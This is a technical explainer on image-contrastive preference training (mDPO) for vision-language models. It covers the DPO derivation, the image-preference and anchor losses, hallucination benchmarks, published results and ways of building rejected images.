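# Image-contrastive preference training: keeping the answer fixed and varying the image

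## How vision-language models are trained on preferences, and why the image can drop out

Image-contrastive preference training is a way of fine-tuning vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. These models often hallucinate, meaning they make statements the image does not support, such as reporting a fire hydrant on an empty street corner. A common remedy is to train the model on pairs of answers to the same question about the same image, with one answer marked as better. This works less well than expected because the model can often learn which answer is better from the wording alone. Image-contrastive methods therefore add a second kind of comparison, in which the answer stays the same and the image changes.

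### From an image and a question to a probability

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that most vision-language models use an adapter to connect a vision encoder and a language model that were first trained separately. In LLaVA, an open model family used in much of the research in this field, the encoder is CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. CLIP turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, and a linear layer projects them into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model then processes the projected vectors together with the question. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses the same architecture.

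It then produces the answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image $m$, the question $x$ and whatever part of the answer it has already produced. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, m) = \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, m, y_{<t})$$

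Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with adjustable weights $\theta$, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before position $t$. The image is just one of the inputs at each step. After the words "a man riding a", a language model can give "horse" or "bicycle" a high probability without any image. Computing the same sum without the image gives $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability of the answer given the question alone. Much of the diagnosis below relies on comparing the two quantities.

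Preference training comes late and uses much less data than the earlier stages. *MDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B was pretrained on 558,000 image-text pairs, then trained on 665,000 examples of instructions with answers. Most work on preference training before that paper used around 10,000 pairs.

### What a preference pair contains

A preference pair consists of an image, a question and two answers, with a label marking the better one. By convention, $y_w$ ("winning") is the preferred answer and $y_l$ ("losing") is the rejected one. Sun and colleagues collected 10,000 such comparisons from crowdworkers for about $3,000. They told workers to pick the answer with fewer hallucinations, and to consider helpfulness only if the two answers tied. Other datasets take their labels from a strong vision-language model. Silkie, which appears often in this literature,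 has 80,000 comparisons gathered with 12 models.

In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, LLaVA was asked for the gender of the person riding the motorcycle in a photograph where nobody is riding it, and it answered that the rider is a woman. A useful preference pair would set that answer against one that says nobody is riding, because you can tell which answer is right only by looking at the image.

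### Direct preference optimization

The older way to use such pairs is to train a separate reward model to score answers, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a single loss on the pairs can replace both steps. They worked only with text, but the same derivation applies to vision-language models, with the image added to the question as input.

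It begins with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical account of pairwise choices. Each answer has an unobserved reward $r$, and the chance that a judge prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x, m) = \sigma\big(r(x, m, y_w) - r(x, m, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%.

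Next comes the goal of the training. The model should earn a high reward without straying far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of itself from before the training. A constant $\beta$ sets the price of straying, which the objective measures by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models' distributions over answers. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x, m) = \frac{1}{Z(x, m)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, m)\, \exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x, m, y)\right)$$

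The best model multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Dividing by the partition function $Z(x, m)$, the sum of these products over every possible answer, makes the probabilities add up to one. Because there are so many possible answers, even estimating this sum takes a lot of computation.

Rafailov and colleagues avoid having to. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

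$$r(x, m, y) = \beta \big[ \log \pi^*(y \mid x, m) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, m) \big] + \beta \log Z(x, m)$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward: $\beta$ times the log of how much more probable the answer has become since the reference model. The second term depends on the image and the question but not on the answer. Both answers in a pair share one image and one question, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x, m)$, and it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one from the other. (It does not cancel when the two sides have different images, which makes trouble for image-contrastive losses.) Put the model under training in place of the ideal one and write $\hat r_\theta$ for its implicit reward. What remains is the DPO loss:

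$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big( \hat r_\theta(y_w) - \hat r_\theta(y_l) \big), \qquad \hat r_\theta(y) = \beta \big[ \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, m) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, m) \big]$$

At the start of training, the model equals its reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, with $\beta = 0.1$ as in Wang and colleagues, the difference in implicit reward becomes 0.139 and the loss falls to 0.626. Each update raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with the most weight on pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order.

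### How the loss can fall without the image

Nothing in this derivation ensures that the model learns its preference from the image. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, make the gap visible with a little algebra. Let the image's contribution to an answer be the amount by which the image raises the answer's log-probability:

$$\ell_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, m) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

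The model's margin between the two answers then splits into two parts:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, m)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, m)} = \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}}_{\Delta_{\text{text}}} + \underbrace{\ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_l)}_{\Delta_{\text{image}}}$$

This identity holds for any model. The DPO loss depends on the left-hand side and on the reference model's margin, which stays constant. If training widens the margin by 5 and $\beta = 0.1$, the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.474, whether the 5 came from the text part, the image part or a mixture of the two.

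Which part grows then depends on what is easiest to learn from the data. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* that the two answers in a typical pair often differ more in word choice and style than in anything visible. If the preferred answers in a dataset tend to be more cautious, a model can lower its loss on most pairs by making cautious phrasing more probable for every image.

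Even when answers are carefully labeled for truthfulness, a model can still learn to prefer the right ones without using the image. If the rejected answers in a dataset often add a plausible but absent object, like the fire hydrant in the street scene, the model can learn to mention hydrants less often. This lowers its loss and makes it hallucinate fewer hydrants, but it gets no better at telling whether one is there. Ordinary preference pairs don't penalize this because they include no case where the same answer is right for one image and wrong for another.

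### Evidence that it happens

Wang and colleagues tested the idea directly. They used DPO to train two versions of Bunny-v1.0-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 preference pairs from Silkie. They trained one version on the pairs as they were and the other on the same pairs with every image removed.

The comparison used MMHalBench, a benchmark by Sun and colleagues with 96 open-ended questions about images, in eight question types. GPT-4 scores each answer from 0 to 6, with higher scores being better. The hallucination rate is the share of answers that score 0 to 2. Bunny scored 2.11 before preference training and 2.28 after ordinary DPO. When the images were left out of DPO, it scored about the same or slightly better.

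In the control run, the images in the preference data added nothing measurable to what DPO taught. But the test covered one small model and 96 questions, and ordinary DPO had gained only 0.17 points, so it could have missed a modest benefit from the images. The finished model may still have used images, since Bunny had learned to do so in its earlier training. Others had blamed poor preference data for DPO's uneven results on vision-language models, but the control run suggests that the objective is also a cause. Bunny's score under ordinary DPO also did not rise steadily as more pairs of the same kind were added. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO slightly lowered the MMHalBench score, from 2.19 to 2.14, and raised the hallucination rate from 57% to 65%.

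In *Language Bias in LVLMs*, Chen and Li (2026) tracked how much each answer's log-probability rose over the reference model during training, both with the image in the input and without it. The gain with the image minus the text-only gain equals the change in the image's contribution $\ell$. In a DPO run on LLaVA-1.5-7B with the RLHF-V dataset (5,700 pairs), the text-only gain for preferred answers was larger than the gain with the image, so the image's contribution to those answers shrank as the model learned to prefer them. Their training loss added a term to DPO that rewards raising the probability of the preferred answer. On the newer Qwen2.5-VL-3B, there was still a text-only gain, but the gain with the image exceeded it. The problem is therefore probably milder in newer models than the LLaVA results suggest.

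Chen and Li also had three annotators count errors in the descriptions that models wrote for 100 photographs. DPO reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's total from 155 to 137. The total fell because the model named fewer objects that were not there, but errors rose in nearly all the other categories, which covered attributes, states, numbers, actions and relations. This is roughly what one would expect if the model had learned which objects to leave out but not how to check the image for them.

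Feng and colleagues provide weaker evidence by comparing LLaVA's internal representations of 200 samples of original images and copies with the key content masked out. The two sets of representations largely overlapped, both before and after DPO. But the sets could overlap even if each masked image's representation were far from its original's, so the overlap does not show that the model failed to distinguish masked images from their originals.

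Part of the weakness is there before preference training begins. Wu and colleagues measured how surprising a caption is to a base vision-language model, using perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid \cdot)\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and the dot stands for whatever input the model receives. Lower perplexity means a less surprising text. They drew 1,000 random examples from CounterCurate, a dataset of paired images that differ in a stated detail, for instance a dog in one and a cat in the other. The caption fits one image and contradicts the other. A model that used the image well should find the caption least surprising next to the image it describes. On average the order was the reverse: perplexity was lowest with no image at all, higher with the contradicting image, and highest with the matching one.

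The low figure for the no-image condition may be an effect of caption length. A model tuned for conversations about pictures might favor longer answers when a picture is present, which would make a short caption unlikely whatever its content. Length cannot explain the gap between the two images, because the caption is the same in both cases. But the two images may differ in more than the dog and the cat, since most altered images in such datasets come from editing or generation software. Even so, if the model had relied much on the image's content, the matching image should have had some advantage, and on average it had none.

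### The benchmarks

Besides MMHalBench, five benchmarks recur in the work on image-contrastive training.

Object HalBench measures how often a model mentions objects that are not in an image when describing it in detail. Its CHAIR scores come from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018). CHAIR<sub>i</sub> is the share of all mentioned objects that are hallucinated. CHAIR<sub>s</sub> was originally the share of sentences containing a hallucinated object, but later papers compute it over whole responses. Lower is better for both. The usual set-up, which uses eight prompts and ChatGPT to extract the object names, comes from *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023). Chen and Li show a correct description that loses points for mentioning a stove and a bottle because the annotators had not listed them. They also note that a model can improve its score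 by repeating a few obvious objects.

AMBER, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, has 1,004 images and two tasks. In the first the model describes the image, and four metrics apply:

| AMBER metric | What it measures | Better |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIR | share of mentioned objects that are not in the image | lower |
| Cover | share of the annotated objects that the description mentions | higher |
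| Hal | share of descriptions with any hallucinated object | lower |
| Cog | share of mentioned objects that are absent but that annotators judged easy to imagine there | lower |

Cover penalizes models that avoid errors by saying less. The second task consists of yes/no questions, scored by accuracy and F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall). Higher is better for both.

*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,129 yes/no questions about 346 images. Human editors altered 181 of the images so that the right answer changes. The benchmark reports plain accuracy (aAcc), the share of images on which the model gets every question right (fAcc), and the share of questions it gets right for every version of the image (qAcc). A model that answers from the question alone will do badly on qAcc wherever the editing has reversed the answer.

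MMVP, from Tong and colleagues, uses 150 pairs of images that CLIP encodes almost identically although they plainly differ. For each pair, a model must answer a question, such as whether a dog faces left or right, and it earns a point only if it is correct for both images. Guessing yields 25%, and people answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Scores are not always comparable between papers. LLaVA-1.5 scored below 25% in the original study, but Wu and colleagues report 56.0 for the 7B version, which suggests that they count single questions instead of pairs.

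*Towards VQA Models That Can Read* (Singh, Natarajan and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextVQA, a set of 45,336 questions on 28,408 images. Answering them requires reading text in the image, such as a sign or a label. Models are scored on accuracy.

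## The image-preference loss step by step

Because the problem seemed to lie partly in DPO's objective, Wang and colleagues modified it. Their method, mDPO, keeps the ordinary DPO loss and adds one term that compares the same answer under two images and another that penalizes the model when the preferred answer becomes less likely.

### The three terms

Each training example now contains a question $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$, a rejected answer $y_l$, the true image $m$ and a rejected image $m'$. In mDPO, $m'$ is a random crop of $m$. Because an answer can now appear with either image, the implicit reward has to name the image:

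$$\hat r_\theta(m, y) = \beta \big[ \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, m) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, m) \big]$$

The response-preference, image-preference and anchor terms are then

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{response}} &= -\log \sigma\big( \hat r_\theta(m, y_w) - \hat r_\theta(m, y_l) \big) \\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} &= -\log \sigma\big( \hat r_\theta(m, y_w) - \hat r_\theta(m', y_w) \big) \\
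\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} &= -\log \sigma\big( \hat r_\theta(m, y_w) - \delta \big)
\end{aligned}$$

and mDPO adds them with equal weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mDPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{response}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}$$

The response-preference term is the DPO loss as before. The image-preference term has the same form, but its two sides share the answer and differ in the image. The partition functions do not cancel here, and mDPO leaves them out. The anchor term compares the preferred answer's implicit reward with a fixed number $\delta$. Wang and colleagues set $\delta = 0$, which is the implicit reward of an answer as probable as it was before training.

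Nothing in these formulas is specific to images. *Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies the same three terms to models that take audio as input, again with $\delta = 0$, and reports that each term helped.

### The gradient of the image term

Write $u$ for the margin inside the image-preference term, so that $u = \hat r_\theta(m, y_w) - \hat r_\theta(m', y_w)$. The derivative of $-\log \sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$, and the reference model's probabilities are constants, so the chain rule gives

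$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-u) \big[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, m) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, m') \big]$$

Training moves the weights against the gradient, which raises the answer's log-probability under the true image and lowers it under the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-u)$ scales the update. It is 0.5 at the start, when the margin is zero, and falls to 0.40 at a margin of 0.4 and 0.12 at a margin of 2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap between the two log-probabilities must grow by 20 to reach a margin of 2, so the factor shrinks slowly.

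Both log-probabilities come from the same weights, which matters for what the model can learn. If a change in the weights makes the answer more probable by the same amount under both images, its effects cancel in the bracket and the loss stays where it was. Much of this cancelling happens word by word. Take the answer "There is a fire hydrant on the corner", with one image that shows the hydrant and another that doesn't. The model predicts "is" and "a" about equally well from either image, so their gradients nearly cancel. Most of the push falls on "fire", the point at which the image makes a difference. ("Hydrant" is easy to guess after that.)

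Feng and colleagues' split of the log-probability into a text part and an image part makes the point exact. Write $\ell_\theta(m)$ for image $m$'s contribution to the log-probability of $y_w$. The text part is the same for both images, so it drops out of the difference:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, m) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, m') = \ell_\theta(m) - \ell_\theta(m')$$

The image-preference term therefore falls only when the difference between the two images' contributions grows, whereas the ordinary DPO loss can fall through the text part alone.

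Lowering $\ell_\theta(m')$ reduces the loss just as much as raising $\ell_\theta(m)$. A model can therefore also make progress by assigning its answers lower probability whenever the image is a crop, but that behavior isn't useful. The training helps with ordinary images only if telling $m$ from $m'$ requires examining the image the way a real question does, and that depends on how $m'$ is made.

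### The gap has to grow

The margin can also be rearranged so that the trained model's two log-probabilities stand together, followed by the reference model's:

$$u = \beta \Big[ \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, m)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, m')}}_{\text{trained gap}} - \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x, m)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x, m')}}_{\text{reference gap}} \Big]$$

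The loss depends on how much the gap between the images has grown relative to the reference model, not on how large the gap is. The loss starts at 0.693 whether the model initially gives the answer a much higher probability under the true image or the same probability under both images.

Because of the same property, the loss can fall while the model still ranks the images in the wrong order. Suppose the reference gap is −5, so the answer is more probable under the rejected image. If training narrows the gap to −1, the margin is 0.4 and the loss has dropped to 0.513, but the answer is still more probable under the rejected image. This may not be rare, since Wu and colleagues found that captions were on average less probable under the matching image than under the contradicting one. It therefore helps to check the raw gap as well as the margin during training.

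### A worked example, and what the anchor is for

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −42 under the true image and −45 under the rejected one. Here are two ways the training might go:

| | Before training | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, true image | −42 | −40 | −43 |
| Log-probability, rejected image | −45 | −47 | −50 |
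| Gap between the images | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Implicit reward, true image | 0 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Implicit reward, rejected image | 0 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Margin $u$ | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Image-preference loss | 0.693 | 0.513 | 0.513 |
| Anchor loss ($\delta = 0$) | 0.693 | 0.598 | 0.744 |
| Sum of the two | 1.386 | 1.111 | 1.257 |

In run A, the answer became about seven times as probable under the true image. In run B, its probability fell to 37% of its earlier value, although it is the correct answer for that image. The image-preference loss is the same in both runs because adding the same amount to both log-probabilities does not change their difference. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026), a paper on models that read microscope slides of tissue, makes the same observation about ordinary DPO and its two answers. Only the anchor loss differs between run A and run B.

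Run B can happen even though the gradient pushes the log-probability up under the true image, again because the same weights process both inputs. The inputs contain the same question and answer, and often similar pictures, so a step that makes the answer less probable under $m'$ can easily make it less probable under $m$ too. If the drop under $m'$ is larger, the margin still widens.

This kind of decline is well documented in ordinary DPO. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a manual page for the company's TRL training library, notes that DPO usually widens the margin by making rejected answers less probable rather than preferred ones more probable. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both answers toward zero. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, describe the same decline in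 vision-language models and argue that it does more harm there because, as the correct answer loses probability, the model stops using the visual evidence and relies on what usually goes with the words.

The anchor is a soft constraint. In run B, the image-preference and anchor losses still add up to less than they did before training (1.257 against 1.386), so the anchor does not prevent that outcome. It only makes the combined loss lower in run A than in run B. The anchor also stays active once the implicit reward is above $\delta$. It keeps pushing up the probability of the preferred answer, but its gradient shrinks as the reward grows. Wang and colleagues also tried adding anchors on the rejected side, but the standard mDPO loss anchors only the preferred answer.

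### One training update

An update with the full loss goes like this:

1. Take a batch of examples, and make or load the rejected image for each.
2. Run the frozen reference model on three inputs: the true image with the preferred answer, the true image with the rejected answer, and the rejected image with the preferred answer. For each input, add up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, leaving out the question and the image.
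3. Run the model under training on the same three inputs, this time keeping the intermediate values that backpropagation needs.
4. Subtract the reference log-probabilities from the trained ones and multiply by $\beta$. This gives three implicit rewards.
5. Compute the three losses from these rewards, add them, average over the batch, and update the weights.

The anchor uses a reward that the other terms already need, so it adds no model runs. Ordinary DPO takes two runs of each model per example, and the image-preference term adds a third. If the rejected images stay the same during training, step 2 can run once for the whole dataset before training starts. If the rejected image is a new random crop at every training step, its part of step 2 can't be computed in advance.

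By this count, mDPO should take about one and a half times as long as DPO, but the measured difference can be larger. In *LPOI*, Pesaran zadeh, Oh and Kim (2025) timed one epoch (a full pass through the data) on 5,000 examples with a single RTX A6000 GPU. DPO took 2.2 hours and mDPO took 4.0, or 1.8 times as long. An implementation that scores the preferred answer under the true image twice, once for each comparison, would take about twice as long as DPO.

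*MCM-DPO* (2025) reports a much smaller increase in training time for a loss with seven terms, some of which also contrast images. Training took 5 hours on four A100 GPUs, compared with 4.6 for DPO. The paper attributes this to all seven terms sharing one forward and backward pass. But a model has to process an answer again for every new image, so the added time can be this small only if the DPO run left much of the hardware idle. It is safer to plan for 1.5 to 2 times DPO's training time.

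### Published settings

Wang and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$. They trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. This has a side benefit for DPO-style losses, because switching the added matrices off gives back the reference model, with no need for a second copy in memory. Pesaran zadeh and colleagues later reran mDPO with gentler settings:

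| Setting | mDPO (2024) | Rerun on LLaVA-1.5 | Rerun on Idefics2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference examples | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Epochs | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Learning rate | 1e-5 | 1e-6 | 5e-6 |
| Batch size | 32 | 64 | 64 |
| LoRA rank | 64 | 8 | 8 |
| LoRA alpha (scales the added matrices) | 128 | 8 | 8 |

The rerun on LLaVA-1.5 used a tenth of the learning rate and a third of the epochs, and mDPO still clearly beat DPO in the results below, so the method does not seem to depend on a narrow choice of settings. The 2024 values are reasonable for a first attempt, and their learning rate matches the roughly 1e-5 that Hugging Face suggests for DPO with LoRA.

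### Software

Some training libraries can handle a rejected image without custom code. The *Custom Dataset* page in the documentation for ms-swift, an open-source training toolkit, describes a field called `rejected_images`. In the page's example, the question is "What is this?" and the chosen and rejected answers are both "This is a kitten." The true image is a photograph of a kitten, and the rejected image is a photograph of a puppy. Running the toolkit's DPO loss on such an entry computes exactly the image-preference term.

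Each entry must contain a rejected answer, a rejected image, or both, but an mDPO entry should contain only one. With both in one entry, the trainer would compare the preferred answer under the true image with the rejected answer under the rejected image. The model could then rank the two sides by their wording, which the image term is meant to prevent. Each example should therefore have two entries, one with a rejected answer and one with a rejected image. The average loss is then half the sum of the two terms. The preferred answer goes through the model twice under the true image, so a pass through the data takes about twice as much compute as in DPO.

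TRL's DPO trainer also supports vision-language models, but both answers in each example share the same image or list of images, so adding an image-preference term requires custom data loading and a custom loss. TRL can combine several losses with chosen weights, including the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred answer. Like the anchor, this loss encourages a higher probability for the preferred answer, but it doesn't use the reference model. According to the documentation, long inputs should not be truncated to a maximum length, because this can remove image tokens and cause errors.

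TRL logs the average implicit reward of the preferred and rejected sides separately, as `rewards/chosen` and `rewards/rejected`. Both are worth watching in run B. If the margin between them grows while `rewards/chosen` falls below zero, the model is learning its preferences by making good answers less likely.

### The results of 2024

Wang and colleagues trained both of their models on 10,000 Silkie pairs, once with DPO and once with mDPO. In this table, higher is better for the MMHalBench score and lower is better for everything else:

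| | MMHalBench score | MMHalBench hallucination rate | Object HalBench CHAIR<sub>s</sub> | Object HalBench CHAIR<sub>i</sub> | AMBER Hal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-v1.0-3B | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0 | 8.9 | 64.9 |
| with DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3 | 7.6 | 58.9 |
| with mDPO | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0 | 4.6 | 37.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.19 | 57% | 54.7 | 15.9 | 34.7 |
| with DPO | 2.14 | 65% | 49.0 | 13.0 | 34.5 |
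| with mDPO | 2.39 | 54% | 35.7 | 9.8 | 24.5 |

The clearest gains are in free descriptions. The share of responses with a hallucinated object was 17 points lower than with DPO on Bunny and 13 points lower on LLaVA. Some of Bunny's drop may come from less complete descriptions, since they also mentioned fewer of the objects actually in the image. On MMHalBench, LLaVA improved much less than Bunny. Its hallucination rate of 54% is only three points below the untrained model's, a difference of about three answers out of 96.

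Human judges compared Bunny's answers after DPO and after mDPO. They found the mDPO answer at least as good on 89% of the questions and preferred the DPO answer on the other 11%. The 89% includes ties, so judges preferred the mDPO answer less often than that figure suggests.

About half of Bunny's improvement on MMHalBench came from one of the benchmark's eight question types. These questions have a false premise, such as the one about the rider of a motorcycle that nobody is riding. Their average score was 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. Each type has 12 questions, so these gained 32 points in total, out of about 65 for the whole benchmark.

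Indiscriminate contradiction, without any better use of the image, is unlikely to be the main reason the model scored higher on false premises. It would have lowered scores on questions whose premises are true, but the other 84 questions gained about 0.4 points each on average. The model's ability to reject false premises is still far from reliable. After Pesaran zadeh and colleagues did their own mDPO training on LLaVA-1.5-7B, it still answered the motorcycle question by saying that the rider was a woman.

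### Which term does the work

Wang and colleagues also trained Bunny with each of the new terms left out. The response-preference term was always present. These are the Object HalBench CHAIR<sub>s</sub> scores, where lower is better:

| | Without image term | With image term |
|---|---|---|
| Without anchor | 44.3 | 34.3 |
| With anchor | 40.3 | 27.0 |

The top left cell is ordinary DPO. Adding the image term lowers the score by 10.0 points without the anchor and by 13.3 with it. Adding the anchor lowers it by 4.0 points without the image term and by 7.3 with it. So the image term contributes more, and each has a somewhat larger effect when the other is present. This fits the worked example, where the image term can be satisfied by making the answer less probable under both images, which the anchor penalizes. But these results come from one small model, so the extra 3.3 points from combining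 the terms could be partly due to chance.

The anchor matters in later work too. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, included anchor terms in a newer objective and tested it on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B. Removing them lowered the average over five benchmarks from 63.35 to 61.15, a larger drop than from removing any other component they tested. Scores fell mostly on questions about which objects are present and what they are like. HallusionBench's qAcc, which requires the right answer for every version of an image, rose slightly, from 33.07 to 33.85. The anchor seems to protect the model's general accuracy more than it strengthens the influence of the image, although one ablation isn't enough to establish this.

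The table doesn't show whether the response-preference term is still needed. Pesaran zadeh and colleagues tested this with a variant of the loss that ranks several increasingly masked images instead of comparing two. They trained Idefics2-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 examples. The full loss raised its MMHalBench score from 2.62 to 2.74. Without the response-preference term the score was 2.56, and without the anchor as well it was 2.50, both slightly worse than before training. Comparing images apparently doesn't teach the model enough about what makes a good answer, and the rejected answers supply some of what is missing.

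### Reruns by other groups

Pesaran zadeh and colleagues were proposing a competitor to mDPO, so they had no interest in flattering it. They reproduced its advantage over DPO on LLaVA-1.5 all the same. On the 7B model, CHAIR<sub>s</sub> was 49.7 before training, 42.3 after DPO and 30.7 after mDPO, and the MMHalBench scores were 2.02, 2.00 and 2.40. On the 13B model, CHAIR<sub>s</sub> went from 44.3 to 38.3 with DPO and 33.3 with mDPO. (Scores for the same untrained model differ between the two papers, so only comparisons within a paper mean much.)

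Results for Idefics2-8B were mixed. Its MMHalBench score rose from 2.62 to 2.80 with mDPO and fell to 2.48 with DPO. But its CHAIR<sub>s</sub>, where lower is better, also rose with mDPO, from 6.3 to 7.3, and fell to 6.0 with DPO. The model's descriptions were sparse and rarely mentioned absent objects even before training, so there was little to improve, and a difference of about one point may be noise.

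HallusionBench is more informative because an image-preference term should help on its qAcc measure. Idefics2-8B's qAcc rose from 8.35 to 15.82 with DPO and to 16.48 with mDPO, so ordinary DPO achieved nearly all of the gain.

Training time doesn't explain mDPO's better MMHalBench scores. In another comparison, Pesaran zadeh and colleagues gave each method 20 hours on one GPU with 5,000 examples, enough for nine epochs of DPO or five of mDPO. Idefics2-8B scored 2.29 with DPO and 2.71 with mDPO. Nine epochs may have been too many for DPO, since it scored well below the original model. mDPO has a smaller advantage on newer models. Deng and colleagues used generated pictures as the rejected images and found mDPO ahead of DPO by 1.3 points on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B and 0.7 on LLaVA-OneVision-7B, averaged over their five benchmarks.

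## Making the rejected image by corrupting the original

What a model learns from the image-preference term depends on how the two images differ. The easiest rejected image to make is a corrupted copy of the original, which requires no second photograph and usually no extra model.

Suppose the answer mentions a fire hydrant on the corner. A good corruption hides the hydrant but keeps the rest of the street, so the picture no longer supports the answer and the model can detect this only from the corner. A milder corruption may leave the hydrant visible, in which case the answer is still true and training lowers its probability for a picture it correctly describes. A more severe corruption hides everything, so the model can tell the images apart by their overall look and may learn little more than how to spot a damaged picture.

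This balance is harder to strike with longer answers, because a description that names ten objects is still half true of a crop that shows five of them. The training signal falls mostly on words about whatever the corruption removed. Hiding only the hydrant concentrates the signal on the words about the hydrant, while replacing the whole photograph with a black rectangle spreads it over the words about everything visible that the answer mentions.

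### Cropping

A random crop keeps one rectangle of the image, usually enlarged to the original size. The result still looks like an ordinary photograph, and its contents remain recognizable. Whether it is correctly labeled as the rejected image depends on where the rectangle falls.

Wang and colleagues compared four kinds of rejected image for mDPO on Bunny-v1.0-3B. These are the Object HalBench CHAIR<sub>s</sub> scores, where lower is better:

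| Rejected image | CHAIR<sub>s</sub> |
|---|---|
| Crop, 0–20% | 27.0 |
| Crop, 20–50% | 33.7 |
| MoCo v2 augmentation | 32.3 |
| Random image | 40.7 |

"Crop 0–20%" could mean that the crop keeps at most a fifth of the image or that it removes at most a fifth. The hydrant is usually gone under the first reading, but under the second it is usually still there, so most labels are wrong.

The scores fit the first reading better. A crop that keeps a share $f$ of the area contains a randomly placed point with average probability $f$. Crops that keep 0–20% would therefore still show a small object about 10% of the time, compared with about 35% for crops that keep 20–50%, so the better-scoring setting would also have fewer wrong labels. On the other reading, the best rejected images would be near copies of the originals, and it would be hard to explain why they beat crops that remove more. This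 is an inference from the results, and only the crop function in the released training code can settle the question. Anyone reproducing mDPO exactly should check that function, and anyone writing a new implementation should state the share of the area that the crop keeps.

### Noise

Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount to every pixel value. Small text and distant objects disappear first, while large shapes and broad areas of color last longest. Most work on rejected images takes the noise from diffusion models, which learn to generate pictures by reversing a process that gradually turns a picture into noise. Only the noising half is needed here, so no generator has to run. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, write the noisy image at step $t$ as

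$$m'_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; m + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\; \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 toward 0 as $t$ grows. In a common schedule, the variance added per step rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. That gives these weights:

| Step | Weight of the image | Weight of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| 500 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
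| 700 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

A person can still make out large shapes at step 500, but very little by step 700. The amount of noise at a given step also depends on the schedule. If the variance per step rose to 0.005 instead of 0.02, the image would still have a weight of 0.72 at step 500. The best step counts from different papers are therefore directly comparable only if the schedules match.

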